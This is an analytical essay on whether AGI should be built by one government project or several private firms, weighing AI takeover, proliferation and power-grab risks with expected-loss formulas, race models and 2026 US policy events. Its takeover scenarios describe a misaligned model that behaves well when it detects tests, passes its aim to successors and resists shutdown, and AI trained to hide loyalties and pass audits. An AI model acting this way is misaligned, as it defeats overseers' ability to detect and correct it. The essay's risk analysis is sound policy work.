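# Weighing AI Takeover Risk Against Power Concentration When Choosing How AGI Is Developed

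## The choice of development structure and the three risks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Several companies are trying to build it, and governments have begun to ask whether companies should be the ones to do so. Proposals differ on who would build AGI, how many projects there would be, who would oversee them and who could use the results. Together, these four choices make up a development structure.

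Much of the argument is about whether to merge work on the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, into a single project. A legislator cannot stay neutral, because voting the merger down keeps several projects in competition. Each choice lowers some risks and raises others. With no domestic rival, a single project might take more care over safety, and with perhaps fewer sites to guard, it might have fewer secrets stolen. It would also give its leaders more power than any one company holds now. This account is simplified, and nearly every step in it is open to dispute.

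### Three ways it could go wrong

All of these scenarios involve model weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training sets in an AI system and that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the system, alter it and remove its safeguards without the developer's help.

An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, with each generation helping to design a better one. If one happens, a developer a few months ahead of its rivals could end up with systems far more capable than theirs.

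AI takeover means that AI systems with goals their developers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity's future. For example, a company might run a hundred thousand copies of a model as its research staff after training has left the model with an aim nobody chose. The model behaves well whenever it detects a test, and it builds the same aim into its successors. Those successors come to operate factories, power grids and weapons, and by the time people notice the problem, they cannot switch the systems off. Nothing like this has happened, but frontier models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and this has made loss of control a concern for Congress as well as researchers.

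Proliferation is the spread of AI models, or of weapons they make possible, to actors who could cause a catastrophe. For example, someone might steal a model's weights from a company's servers and pass them on to a small group, which removes the safeguards, follows the model's guidance to engineer a virus, and releases it. The model does what its users ask throughout. The main defence is infosecurity, which protects weights and research secrets against theft and leaks, but once a copy of the weights gets out, that failure is permanent.

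Power concentration means a few people or institutions gain far more control over others than today's checks allow. Suppose one organisation has the only AGI, and hospitals, banks and ministries can no longer do their work without it. The organisation's directors can then set terms for everybody else without breaking any law.

A power grab is the extreme case, in which a small group of humans uses AI to seize lasting control. For example, a president could lose an election but stay in office because the military drones and the software that runs the civil service obey only his staff. In the past he would have needed soldiers and clerks, and some of them would have refused. The AI systems here work exactly as the people controlling them intend, so progress on making AI obedient does not protect against a power grab and may even help the person attempting it.

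### Who holds the weights, and who can say stop

The table sets out the main options. A centralised project is one that has a monopoly, by law or in practice, on frontier development in a country or coalition. The government-run options count as centralised only if private frontier work ends when they begin; otherwise they add one more competitor.

| Structure | Who holds the weights | Who can say stop |
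|---|---|---|
| Private companies under regulation | Each company holds its own | Company management, and regulators as far as the law lets them |
| Single US government project | The project | The president and senior officials; Congress, through laws and money |
| Coalition of governments | A joint body, on some member's territory | The members, under the voting rules they agree |
| UN-led project | An international agency | The agency's governing body, and perhaps the Security Council |
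| Broad open access | Everyone who downloads them | Nobody, once the weights are public |

Events in June 2026 gave a fair test of the first row. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The department acted only days after the launch, citing concern about jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In the same weeks, OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it to a small group of vetted partners.

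So the US government can already order a private developer to stop providing access to a model, at least for a while. The order relied on export controls and concerned two finished models. Halting a training run is a different matter, and may be what counts for takeover risk, since a model can do damage inside the company that trains it. The episode also shows how quickly a power to stop access becomes a power to choose who gets it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted extensive safety testing but, as CNA quotes him, objected to "the government picking the customers."

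Regulation can go much further than this while leaving the companies private. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, published a framework in October 2026 that would require every AI company to obtain a public charter, as national banks do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress itself, smaller ones would need approval from a new federal authority, and all of them would have to seek reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Several projects would formally survive, but each would depend on the government's continued approval. The framework does not yet define "AI company".

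In a single government project, the same officials would decide when to speed up development and when to slow or stop it. Congress could cut off funding, but only if its members knew enough about the secret work to see a reason to. A coalition would spread the decision among governments. One proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network from the 1960s onwards. But a government that hosted the data centres could seize the model weights if it fell out with its partners, regardless of the treaty. A UN-led project would have the same problem, and many more members with conflicting aims. If it operated under the authority of the Security Council, each of the five permanent members could veto an order to stop.

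Open access disperses control of the models more than any other option. It also gives up the ability to shut them down, because a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied the way it can withdraw a service. Those with large computing resources would still have an advantage, so equal access to weights would not mean equal power.

### From the singleton to the Manhattan Project

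The idea of a single controlling body is older than the current AI industry. In "What is a Singleton?" (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word *singleton* for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom argued that a singleton could solve problems that rivals cannot, such as arms races, but could also be terrible, and these are the two sides of today's argument.

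In 2024 the idea became a policy proposal. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, which was partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Its definition of AGI was stricter than the one used here, because it included surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission also recommended multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so it is unclear whether it wanted a single project or extensive public funding for several.

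The following month Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared the opposing considerations in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which its publisher, Forethought, describes as a rough research note. It examines how merging several Western projects into one would change race dynamics (the pressure on developers to move faster or spend less on safety because rivals might reach AGI first), power concentration and infosecurity. It then considers how each change would affect the risks of takeover, proliferation and dictatorship, and leans against centralising, with much uncertainty. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the risks of takeover and proliferation together outweigh the danger from concentrated power, but admit that "we haven't modeled it out".

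That admission matters more than the verdict. People had been proposing to reorganise an entire industry without weighing the risks against each other, and two careful critics of the idea said they had not done so either.

Some supporters of a merger reply that it will happen anyway, so it is better to push early for a good version. Forethought considers three arguments that a merger is inevitable. One is that training runs may become so expensive that only one project can pay for them. But if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can enter, take half the revenue and still cover its costs, and antitrust law also works against a single project. Another argument is that an intelligence explosion could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others. Forethought replies that governments could prevent this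 through outside oversight, or by making the leader share near-frontier models with its rivals. This is the weakest of the replies, because it requires a government to compel the leader when the leader has most to gain from refusing.

The last argument is that the state will get involved for national security reasons. Hadshar and Davidson agree, but point out that governments also work through defence contracts and public-private partnerships. Events in 2026 support their point so far. The US government has vetted releases, negotiated an accord and set up a task force, but it has not merged any companies.

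### Where things stand in December 2026

A few private American companies lead frontier development, and Chinese developers are trying to catch up. On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary, and Zachary Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) bluntly but fairly summarizes its terms as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: technical monitoring of models in training and in use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The government does not appoint a common auditor, and there is no single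 method of testing. When an auditor finds a problem, the company's own board committee is responsible for seeing that it is fixed.

The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Board committees "will aim" to meet by the later date, according to the wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

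Five days after the signing, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to deliver recommendations, which would be due in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Its reported charter, as Hindustan Times summarises it, covers standards for advanced models, civil liberties, the possible harm of excessive regulation, and whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and hacking incidents. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AI systems that hack websites, in remarks reported by MeriTalk (2026). He speaks as a regulator of private firms would, and his remarks give little sign of a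 plan to take them over.

Others do want the government to own them, at least in part. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for a 50 per cent public stake in large AI companies. In June Trump told reporters that he liked the idea of a partnership and that "it would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Public stakes of this kind don't fit neatly into the table above. If the government owned half of every leading company, the projects would still have separate staff and weights, but they would all answer to the same shareholder. Whether that amounts to centralisation in practice depends on the voting rights.

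The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in October with *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, and complains that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. He also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic under which, by his account, regulators would block a model only above a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. Even if he is right about the owners, nationalisation would move the weights to the executive branch, so its supporters need to explain to anyone worried about power grabs why presidents would be safer to trust with them.

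Adam Thierer had argued against government control in June, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He rejects both because officials would end up deciding which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and he thinks broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation can deal with the real problems. He emphasises competition, innovation and free speech. Someone who puts a high probability on AI takeover could accept all of this and still want a merger, if a merger made takeover much less likely.

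OpenAI takes a position between these two in *a blueprint for a federal framework*, which favours federal oversight, arguing that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. OpenAI may also prefer this oversight to the alternatives currently available.

One of those alternatives is that nobody builds the most powerful systems. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) describes as AI that outperforms people across most intellectual tasks. The bill, which remains in committee, would also create a federal department that could approve advanced models before deployment and order dangerous ones shut down.

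The November elections changed the prospects of that bill and every other. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The party has no agreed plan. Associated Press lists the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules. It reports that some lawmakers also want a "kill switch" to ensure that companies can still stop their own systems. Lau and colleagues add that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, reportedly to include audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, the process behind an intelligence explosion. A group of business leaders wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

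All of these leave the work with several private developers and change only who can order a halt. Even they would be hard to enact, because Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and can veto legislation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

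## Setting up the comparison

Hadshar and Davidson did not model the trade-off, but a first model needs only one line of algebra. It measures each of the three dangers by its expected loss, which is the probability of the outcome multiplied by the share of the future's value it would destroy. Based on these dangers alone, the structure with the lower total expected loss is the better choice. The numbers here are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

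### One term at a time

The expected loss from AI takeover is *t* × *a*, where *t* is the probability of takeover under a given structure and *a* is the share of the future's value lost if it happens. If *t* is 0.30 and *a* is 1, meaning that all of that value is lost, the expected loss is 0.30. The probability covers takeover anywhere in the world, so if merging the American companies pushed a Chinese project into cutting corners, the added risk would count toward *t* for the merger.

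Proliferation adds a similar term, *x* times *e*, where *x* is the probability of a catastrophe through proliferation and *e* is the share lost. If *x* is 0.10, and *e* is 0.5 because survivors might rebuild, this term adds another 0.05.

The power grab is less straightforward, because *q* is the probability of a grab *if neither of the other two happens*. It applies only to the futures that remain, and their probability is 1 − *t* − *x*. With *b* for the share lost through a grab, the whole formula is:

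L = t·a + x·e + (1 − t − x)·q·b

If *q* is 0.20 and *b* is 0.8, the last term is 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.8, or 0.096, and the total loss is 0.446.

People disagree about *a*, *e* and *b* as much as about the probabilities. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that rule by a human who had seized the world could plausibly be worse than AI takeover, which would make *b* larger than *a*. A share exceeds 1 if the outcome is worse than having no future at all.

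### Why *q* is conditional

Someone who wants to seize lasting power through AI needs AI that reliably pursues their goals, because otherwise they cannot use it to carry out a long plan, such as setting up a dictatorship. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes this point about systems far better than people at every kind of intellectual work, a higher bar than AGI as defined here. Anyone seizing power also needs a functioning country to seize, which a proliferation catastrophe might not leave them.

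So the higher *t* is, the less a given change in *q* matters. Suppose *x* is zero, *b* is 1 and *q* rises by ten percentage points. If *t* is 0.10, the expected loss rises by 0.09. If *t* is 0.60, it rises by only 0.04, because in most futures the AI systems have already taken control and no human can seize it.

Treating the three outcomes as exclusive is a simplification, because alignment, the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its designers or users want, can be partial. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think partial alignment might prevent a takeover without making catastrophic misuse likely. They also describe the reverse, in which a system obeys well enough to be disastrously misused once but not well enough to rule out takeover. It also matters whom the system obeys. They point out that if it served everyone's interests, its users would have no outsiders to dominate, so a low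 *t* does not by itself imply a high *q*.

Timing blurs the categories further. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), these risks are not one-shot, because the first AGI might be safe enough and a more powerful successor might not be. A dictator could therefore use obedient AI to seize a country and lose it to disobedient AI ten years later. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* recommends thinking of human and AI control as a "messy spectrum". That is probably an accurate description, but adding up probabilities requires a rule to avoid counting the same future twice. The simplest rule is to classify each future by who ends up in lasting control, which puts the dictator example under *t*.

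### Could a coup prevent a takeover?

One objection would reverse the sign of the third term. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 post summarising a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, claims that preventing such coups is worthwhile even if human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on preventing them. A commenter replied that this doesn't follow, because a coup might be good on balance if it ends the race that makes AI takeover likely and destroys a tenth of the future's value instead of all of it.

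The commenter assumes that a coup comes first and lowers the probability of every other future in equal proportion. Let *h* be the probability of such a coup, and *t* the probability of AI takeover if there is no coup. With *x* at zero, the loss becomes h·b + (1 − h)·t·a, which changes by b − t·a per unit increase in *h*. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.1, a higher *h* therefore reduces the expected loss whenever *t* is above 0.10. But in the original formula, a higher *q* can never reduce the loss while *t* stays the same.

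Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the best reply. A coup leader has to trust AI systems to seize power, and can hardly use people to monitor them, since most people oppose the plan. If the systems then hand power to the leader, alignment was probably going well and AI takeover was unlikely anyway. So successful coups mostly replace futures in which nobody would have taken over. That supports putting *q* after *t*.

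Someone replied to Finnveden that the risk of AI takeover might remain high even after a successful coup. Misaligned systems might keep a human figurehead for as long as one was useful, and a society careless enough to allow a coup has probably neglected alignment too. Finnveden answered that if the AI systems are bound to end up in control, the case may count as AI takeover. Classifying futures by who ends up in control also counts it as AI takeover.

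This keeps the formula usable but makes *t* harder to estimate. Another reply in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* notes that a would-be ruler might train AI to hide its loyalties and pass audits, deploy it without proper safeguards, and carry out plans from an AI adviser that nobody has checked. All of these make AI takeover more likely, so an estimate of *t* for a centralised project has to include coups that end in AI takeover.

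### Changes matter more than levels

Suppose *x* is zero, *a* and *b* are both 1, and merging several projects into one raises *q* from 0.05 to 0.15. Whether the merger is worthwhile depends on how it changes *t*.

| Structure | t | q | Loss from AI takeover | Loss from a power grab | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several projects | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| One project, large safety gain | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
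| One project, small safety gain | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.063 | 0.643 |

If the merger cuts takeover risk to 0.40, it is clearly better. If it cuts the risk only to 0.58, it is worse than leaving the companies alone, even though takeover still accounts for about nine times as much of the loss as a power grab. The fact that takeover is the bigger danger is therefore not enough reason to centralise. Centralising would also have to make takeover sufficiently less likely, and people disagree about whether it would.

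Part of the increase in power grabs comes from the lower risk of AI takeover, which leaves more futures where a grab could happen, and not from the merged project's design. In the second row, the total probability of a grab would have risen from 0.02 to 0.03 even if *q* had stayed at 0.05. Any safety measure that works has this side effect, which is not a reason to avoid such measures.

The table favours the merger by assigning no loss to futures that avoid all three outcomes, even though a single project could concentrate a great deal of power without anyone staging a coup. Forethought argues that this would leave most people with less influence and make humanity less likely to reflect collectively and explore many kinds of future. A fourth term could account for this harm. In the second row, 51 per cent of futures avoid all three outcomes, so if this milder harm occurred only under one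 project, it would have to reduce the value of those futures by about a quarter to cancel the merger's advantage of 0.13. A much smaller harm would be enough if the two options were closer in value.

### How much power-grab risk is a safety gain worth?

With *x* at zero, the formula shrinks to L = t·a + (1 − t)·q·b. Raise *t* by a small amount. The loss from takeover grows by *a* times that amount, but the loss from power grabs shrinks by q·b times it, because fewer futures are left in which a grab could happen. The net effect is a − q·b for each unit of *t*. Raising *q* instead adds (1 − t)·b for each unit. Dividing the first result by the second gives the exchange rate between the two risks:

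(a − q·b) / ((1 − t)·b)

This rate is how many points of *q* a person should be willing to accept in return for one point off *t*. With *a* and *b* at 1 and *q* at 0.05, the rate is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, when *t* is 0.10, and 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, when *t* is 0.60. Two people can therefore agree on what a merger would do to each risk and still disagree about the merger, because one of them thinks a takeover is more likely to begin with. The level of risk matters only because it affects this rate. The values *a* and *b* affect it too. If a power grab is half as bad as a takeover, the rate at *t* = 0.60 rises to about 4.9.

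The exchange rate shifts as *t* and *q* move, so it is reliable only for small changes. For a whole merger it is better to calculate the break-even point, the value of *t* at which one project has the same expected loss as several. Write L for the loss under several projects and *q* for the single project's power-grab risk. Setting t·a + (1 − t)·q·b equal to L and solving for *t* gives:

break-even t = (L − q·b) / (a − q·b)

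For the example above, this is (0.62 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or about 0.553. A merger that triples *q* would have to reduce takeover risk from 60 per cent to below 55.3 per cent. That is a cut of about 4.7 points, compared with about four if we used the exchange rate alone.

The answer can be negative, typically when takeover is unlikely to begin with. In that case, even a single project with no takeover risk would be the worse choice. The rule also assumes that *a* is larger than *q*·*b*. With *q* at 0.15, this assumption fails only for someone who thinks a power grab is at least about 6.7 times as bad as a takeover.

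A break-even point makes the question slightly easier, because it only requires judging whether takeover risk under one project is above or below 55 per cent, not estimating the exact figure. Even that may be too fine a distinction, since nobody can estimate takeover risk to within five points. But a merger that had to cut the risk by 30 points to break even would be much easier to reject.

### What "dominate" means

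In Forethought's note, Hadshar and Davidson use "dominate" to mean that one risk outweighs another. In the formula, takeover and proliferation dominate if t·a, perhaps together with x·e, is much larger than the power-grab term. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this is so, partly because they put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than many people's estimates. Even if takeover dominates, the merger can still be the worse option, as in the last row of the table, where takeover dominates by nine to one.

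Decision theorists use the word differently. For them, one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one. This is a far stronger claim, and it is attractive because a dominant option is the right choice whatever probabilities anyone assigns to those cases.

Dominance rarely holds between one project and several. If AI systems turn out to be easy to align, takeover is a minor threat under either structure, and merging the projects mainly adds to the risk of a power grab. If alignment is hard and competing companies would skip the work, merging could prevent a disaster. Neither structure is better in both cases, so the choice depends on how likely each case is. Dominance is easier to find between two versions of the same structure. For example, a single project could have outsiders check its models for hidden loyalties, which are dispositions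 secretly trained into an AI system to serve one person or group. If the checks had no drawbacks, this project would dominate the same project without them. Real checks take time, so this is only approximately true.

### Comparing likely versions

It is easy to win this argument by choosing the versions. A supporter of merging can compare a careful, accountable national project with companies in a reckless race, and an opponent can compare well-regulated companies with a project that answers only to the president. Suppose, again with *a* and *b* at 1 and *x* at zero, that the versions look like this:

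| Version | t | q | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project, run well | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.448 |
| Several projects, regulated well | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.472 |
| Several projects, regulated badly | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.678 |
| One project, run badly | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.706 |

When a good version of one option is compared with a bad version of the other, the good version wins by more than 0.2, whether it is the single project or the several. When both versions are good or both are bad, the gap is under 0.03, and the option that comes out ahead differs between the two cases. Forethought believes the real choice is similar, because the difference between good and bad versions seems to it much more significant than the difference between one project and several.

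A fair comparison uses the version of each structure that would probably come about. Forethought calls these the accessible versions and suspects that their quality is correlated, since both structures depend on the US government doing its job well. A government too careless to regulate five companies is unlikely to run one project carefully. If nobody can tell which version to expect, one can average each structure's losses across its versions, weighted by probability. Using the table's figures, and assuming the government is equally likely to do well with either structure, one project has the lower average loss only if that likelihood is above about 54 per cent.

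Labels can distort the comparison too. In the discussion of Forethought's note, one critic argued that rules strict enough to stop companies racing would amount to centralisation, because a central body would decide who could train what. Davidson and Hadshar use the word only for a single project doing all the pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. Their usage is better for this comparison because, under strict licensing, rival companies still hold their own weights and have their own experts, who can expose each other's misconduct. If strictly licensed projects counted as centralised, "several projects" would mean only badly regulated ones.

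Another commenter objected to comparing the structures on the same date. A merged project with more computing power might reach a dangerous capability earlier, and would then look riskier that year because its models were stronger. The commenter proposed comparing the structures at the same level of capability and treating any change in timing as a separate effect. One of the note's authors accepted that their thinking was probably somewhat confused, but doubted that equal capability would mean an equal incentive to steal the weights. Merging its companies would signal to China that the United States considered AGI decisive, and China might then try harder to steal a model it would otherwise have left alone.

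## Estimating the effect on AI takeover risk

Competition between developers can raise *t* by drawing money, computing power and staff away from safety work, and by making developers less willing to pause once their systems reach human level. Forethought considers the period between human-level and superhuman AI the crucial time to slow down, because that is when AI first threatens humanity's survival and when safety work is especially useful. But a company that pauses for six months loses its lead if a rival is three months behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

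A merger would reduce some of this pressure. How much depends on whether the number of competitors is really what drives it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *m*, where *m* measures enmity. If *m* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

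Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all of them take the same precautions. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s*·*m*. It also runs *d* more risk in the futures it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. The temptation to cut corners stops when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

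s = μ / (m·n)

or at full precaution if this comes to more than 1. With μ at 1, *m* at 0.5 and five teams, *s* is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, the three formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
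|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Its own capability | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

A higher μ means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less, so the risks on the right are lower. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is the middle row at μ = 4, where only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capability. When everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader with a rival close behind drops its precautions to stay ahead. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were effectively ignorant, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now sell their models to the public, where rivals can test them, so the last row is probably closer to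 the truth.

The paper recommends merging teams, but under its formula a merger could fail to reduce the risk. In the first case, the risk depends only on enmity (*m*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*). Suppose five American companies merge into one project and compete with one Chinese project, so *n* falls from six to two. If the two governments then treat AGI as a contest for survival and *m* rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the product is still 1.8 and the risk is still 44 per cent. These values are illustrative, and the model crudely gives every pair of teams the same enmity. Assuming that only two teams would remain is also optimistic, since Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries.

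A bigger limitation for comparing one project with several is that the model assumes a monopoly is safe. In the model, a lone team takes full precautions because it has no competitors, and full precautions always work. A real monopoly could take every precaution it knew of and still fail, or it could hurry because a president wanted results before an election. In *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that AI may need some safety features to work well at all. Including either in the model would weaken the link between competition and disaster.

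*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to two states that must either race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing carries none. When the states are almost level and neither fears catastrophe enough, both race. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. A merger that lengthened the American lead could therefore result in the United States pausing while China continued. The benefit would be limited, because in this model an uncontrolled AI ruins both states, whichever built it.

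### Each project as another gamble

A critic of Forethought's note thought it had missed a simpler problem, which would exist even if nobody raced. Each AGI project is like a draw from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. If one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, there should be as few draws as possible. With *n* independent projects that each have a probability *p* of failing, the probability that at least one fails is

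1 − (1 − p)^n

With an illustrative *p* of 5 per cent, one project carries a 5 per cent risk and five carry about 23 per cent.

Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the unilateralist's curse. Developers will disagree about whether a system is safe, and if any of them can go ahead alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody. This danger comes from differences in judgement, so it would remain even if every system carried the same risk.

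The formula favours a merger less than it seems to, because the risk depends on how many dangerous models are trained rather than how many organisations train them. A single project that trains five generations of dangerous models takes the risk five times, just as five projects training one each would. Merging therefore reduces the number of times the risk is taken only if the merged project trains fewer dangerous models than the separate projects would have trained in total.

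Failures are also unlikely to be independent. Companies use similar training methods and might all overlook the same flaw. If there is an even chance that the five projects either all succeed or all fail, and they otherwise fail independently, the risk that at least one fails falls from 23 to about 14 per cent. But a shared flaw makes it much more likely that all five fail, which would leave no trustworthy AI to help contain them.

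This matters because a single failure might not be enough for a takeover. One of the note's authors replied that a misaligned AI with no equals worried them more than one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. If a takeover required all five independent projects to fail, the probability would be *p*^5, or about one in three million. Whether the risk is closer to that figure or to 23 per cent depends on whether attack is easier than defence. The critic thinks it is, because people die easily and an AI could gain control by threatening a small number of them. That seems plausible for engineered pandemics, for instance. The note's other author expected that, for the next few years, one good project would protect everyone more than one bad project could harm them, but accepted that this could reverse once AI could design weapons that could end the world.

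One careful developer might also make the others safer. It could share an alignment method that works on more capable systems, show by experiment that standard training produces power-seeking AI, or prove that safe practices can be profitable. If these happened, the critic thought the chances that they would meaningfully change the risk were about 75, 30 and 20 per cent respectively. The critic doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors, and had seen little sharing of safety research that was directly useful in products. The experimental result would be easier to share, since publishing it need not reveal how to build a better model.

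Competition may also produce what Forethought calls a race to the top. Rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Customers prefer AI that does what they want, but few could check a claim that a system is aligned, so they would have to rely on a regulator or an independent institute. A merged project would lose the rival experts who look for its faults, and its own staff would have less reason to publicise its mistakes.

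Finally, *p* is not fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on how developers build their systems and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He runs Anthropic, so this is also a defence of his own decision to build such systems. But he is right that the number of projects alone does not determine the risk. Five careful companies with a 2 per cent risk each would carry a combined risk of 9.6 per cent, slightly less than one hurried project with a risk of 10 per cent.

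### Longer leads and less patience

Merging the American companies would end the race between them, though Forethought expects some rivalry between teams inside the project. The benefit would be smaller if regulation had already restrained the companies.

The merger's effect on racing with China is harder to predict. A project that pooled the companies' computing power might develop AGI faster, and a longer lead would give it more time to pause later, so speeding up could reduce the pressure to race. But a larger project would probably be more bureaucratic and have fewer competing ideas. One commenter on the note said that progress in nuclear fusion had slowed drastically after a centralised programme replaced many small projects. Another replied that fusion had probably centralised because it was hard.

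China might respond to an American merger by merging its own projects. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, or steal the project's model weights. Even if the American lead grew, politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might refuse to use the lead for safety. Suppose the merger lengthened the lead from six months to ten but reduced the chance of using it for a pause from 50 to 25 per cent. The expected pause would shrink from 3 months to 2.5. Forethought's best guess is that racing with China would intensify and takeover risk would not fall significantly, though it accepts that this could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to compete.

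Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they cite a researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A secret Chinese programme would leave few public signs, so the evidence that China is not racing is weak. But if China is not racing, a national project launched to beat it could start a race. One of Forethought's authors thinks that centralising for safety would make a real difference, but that centralising to beat China is much more likely.

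*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a US race to build it assume, then AI takeover is both more likely and more harmful. A system able to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's, so losing control of it would be catastrophic. For the advantage to be decisive, the system's abilities would have to grow too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene, which would leave little time to adapt the methods that keep AI under control.

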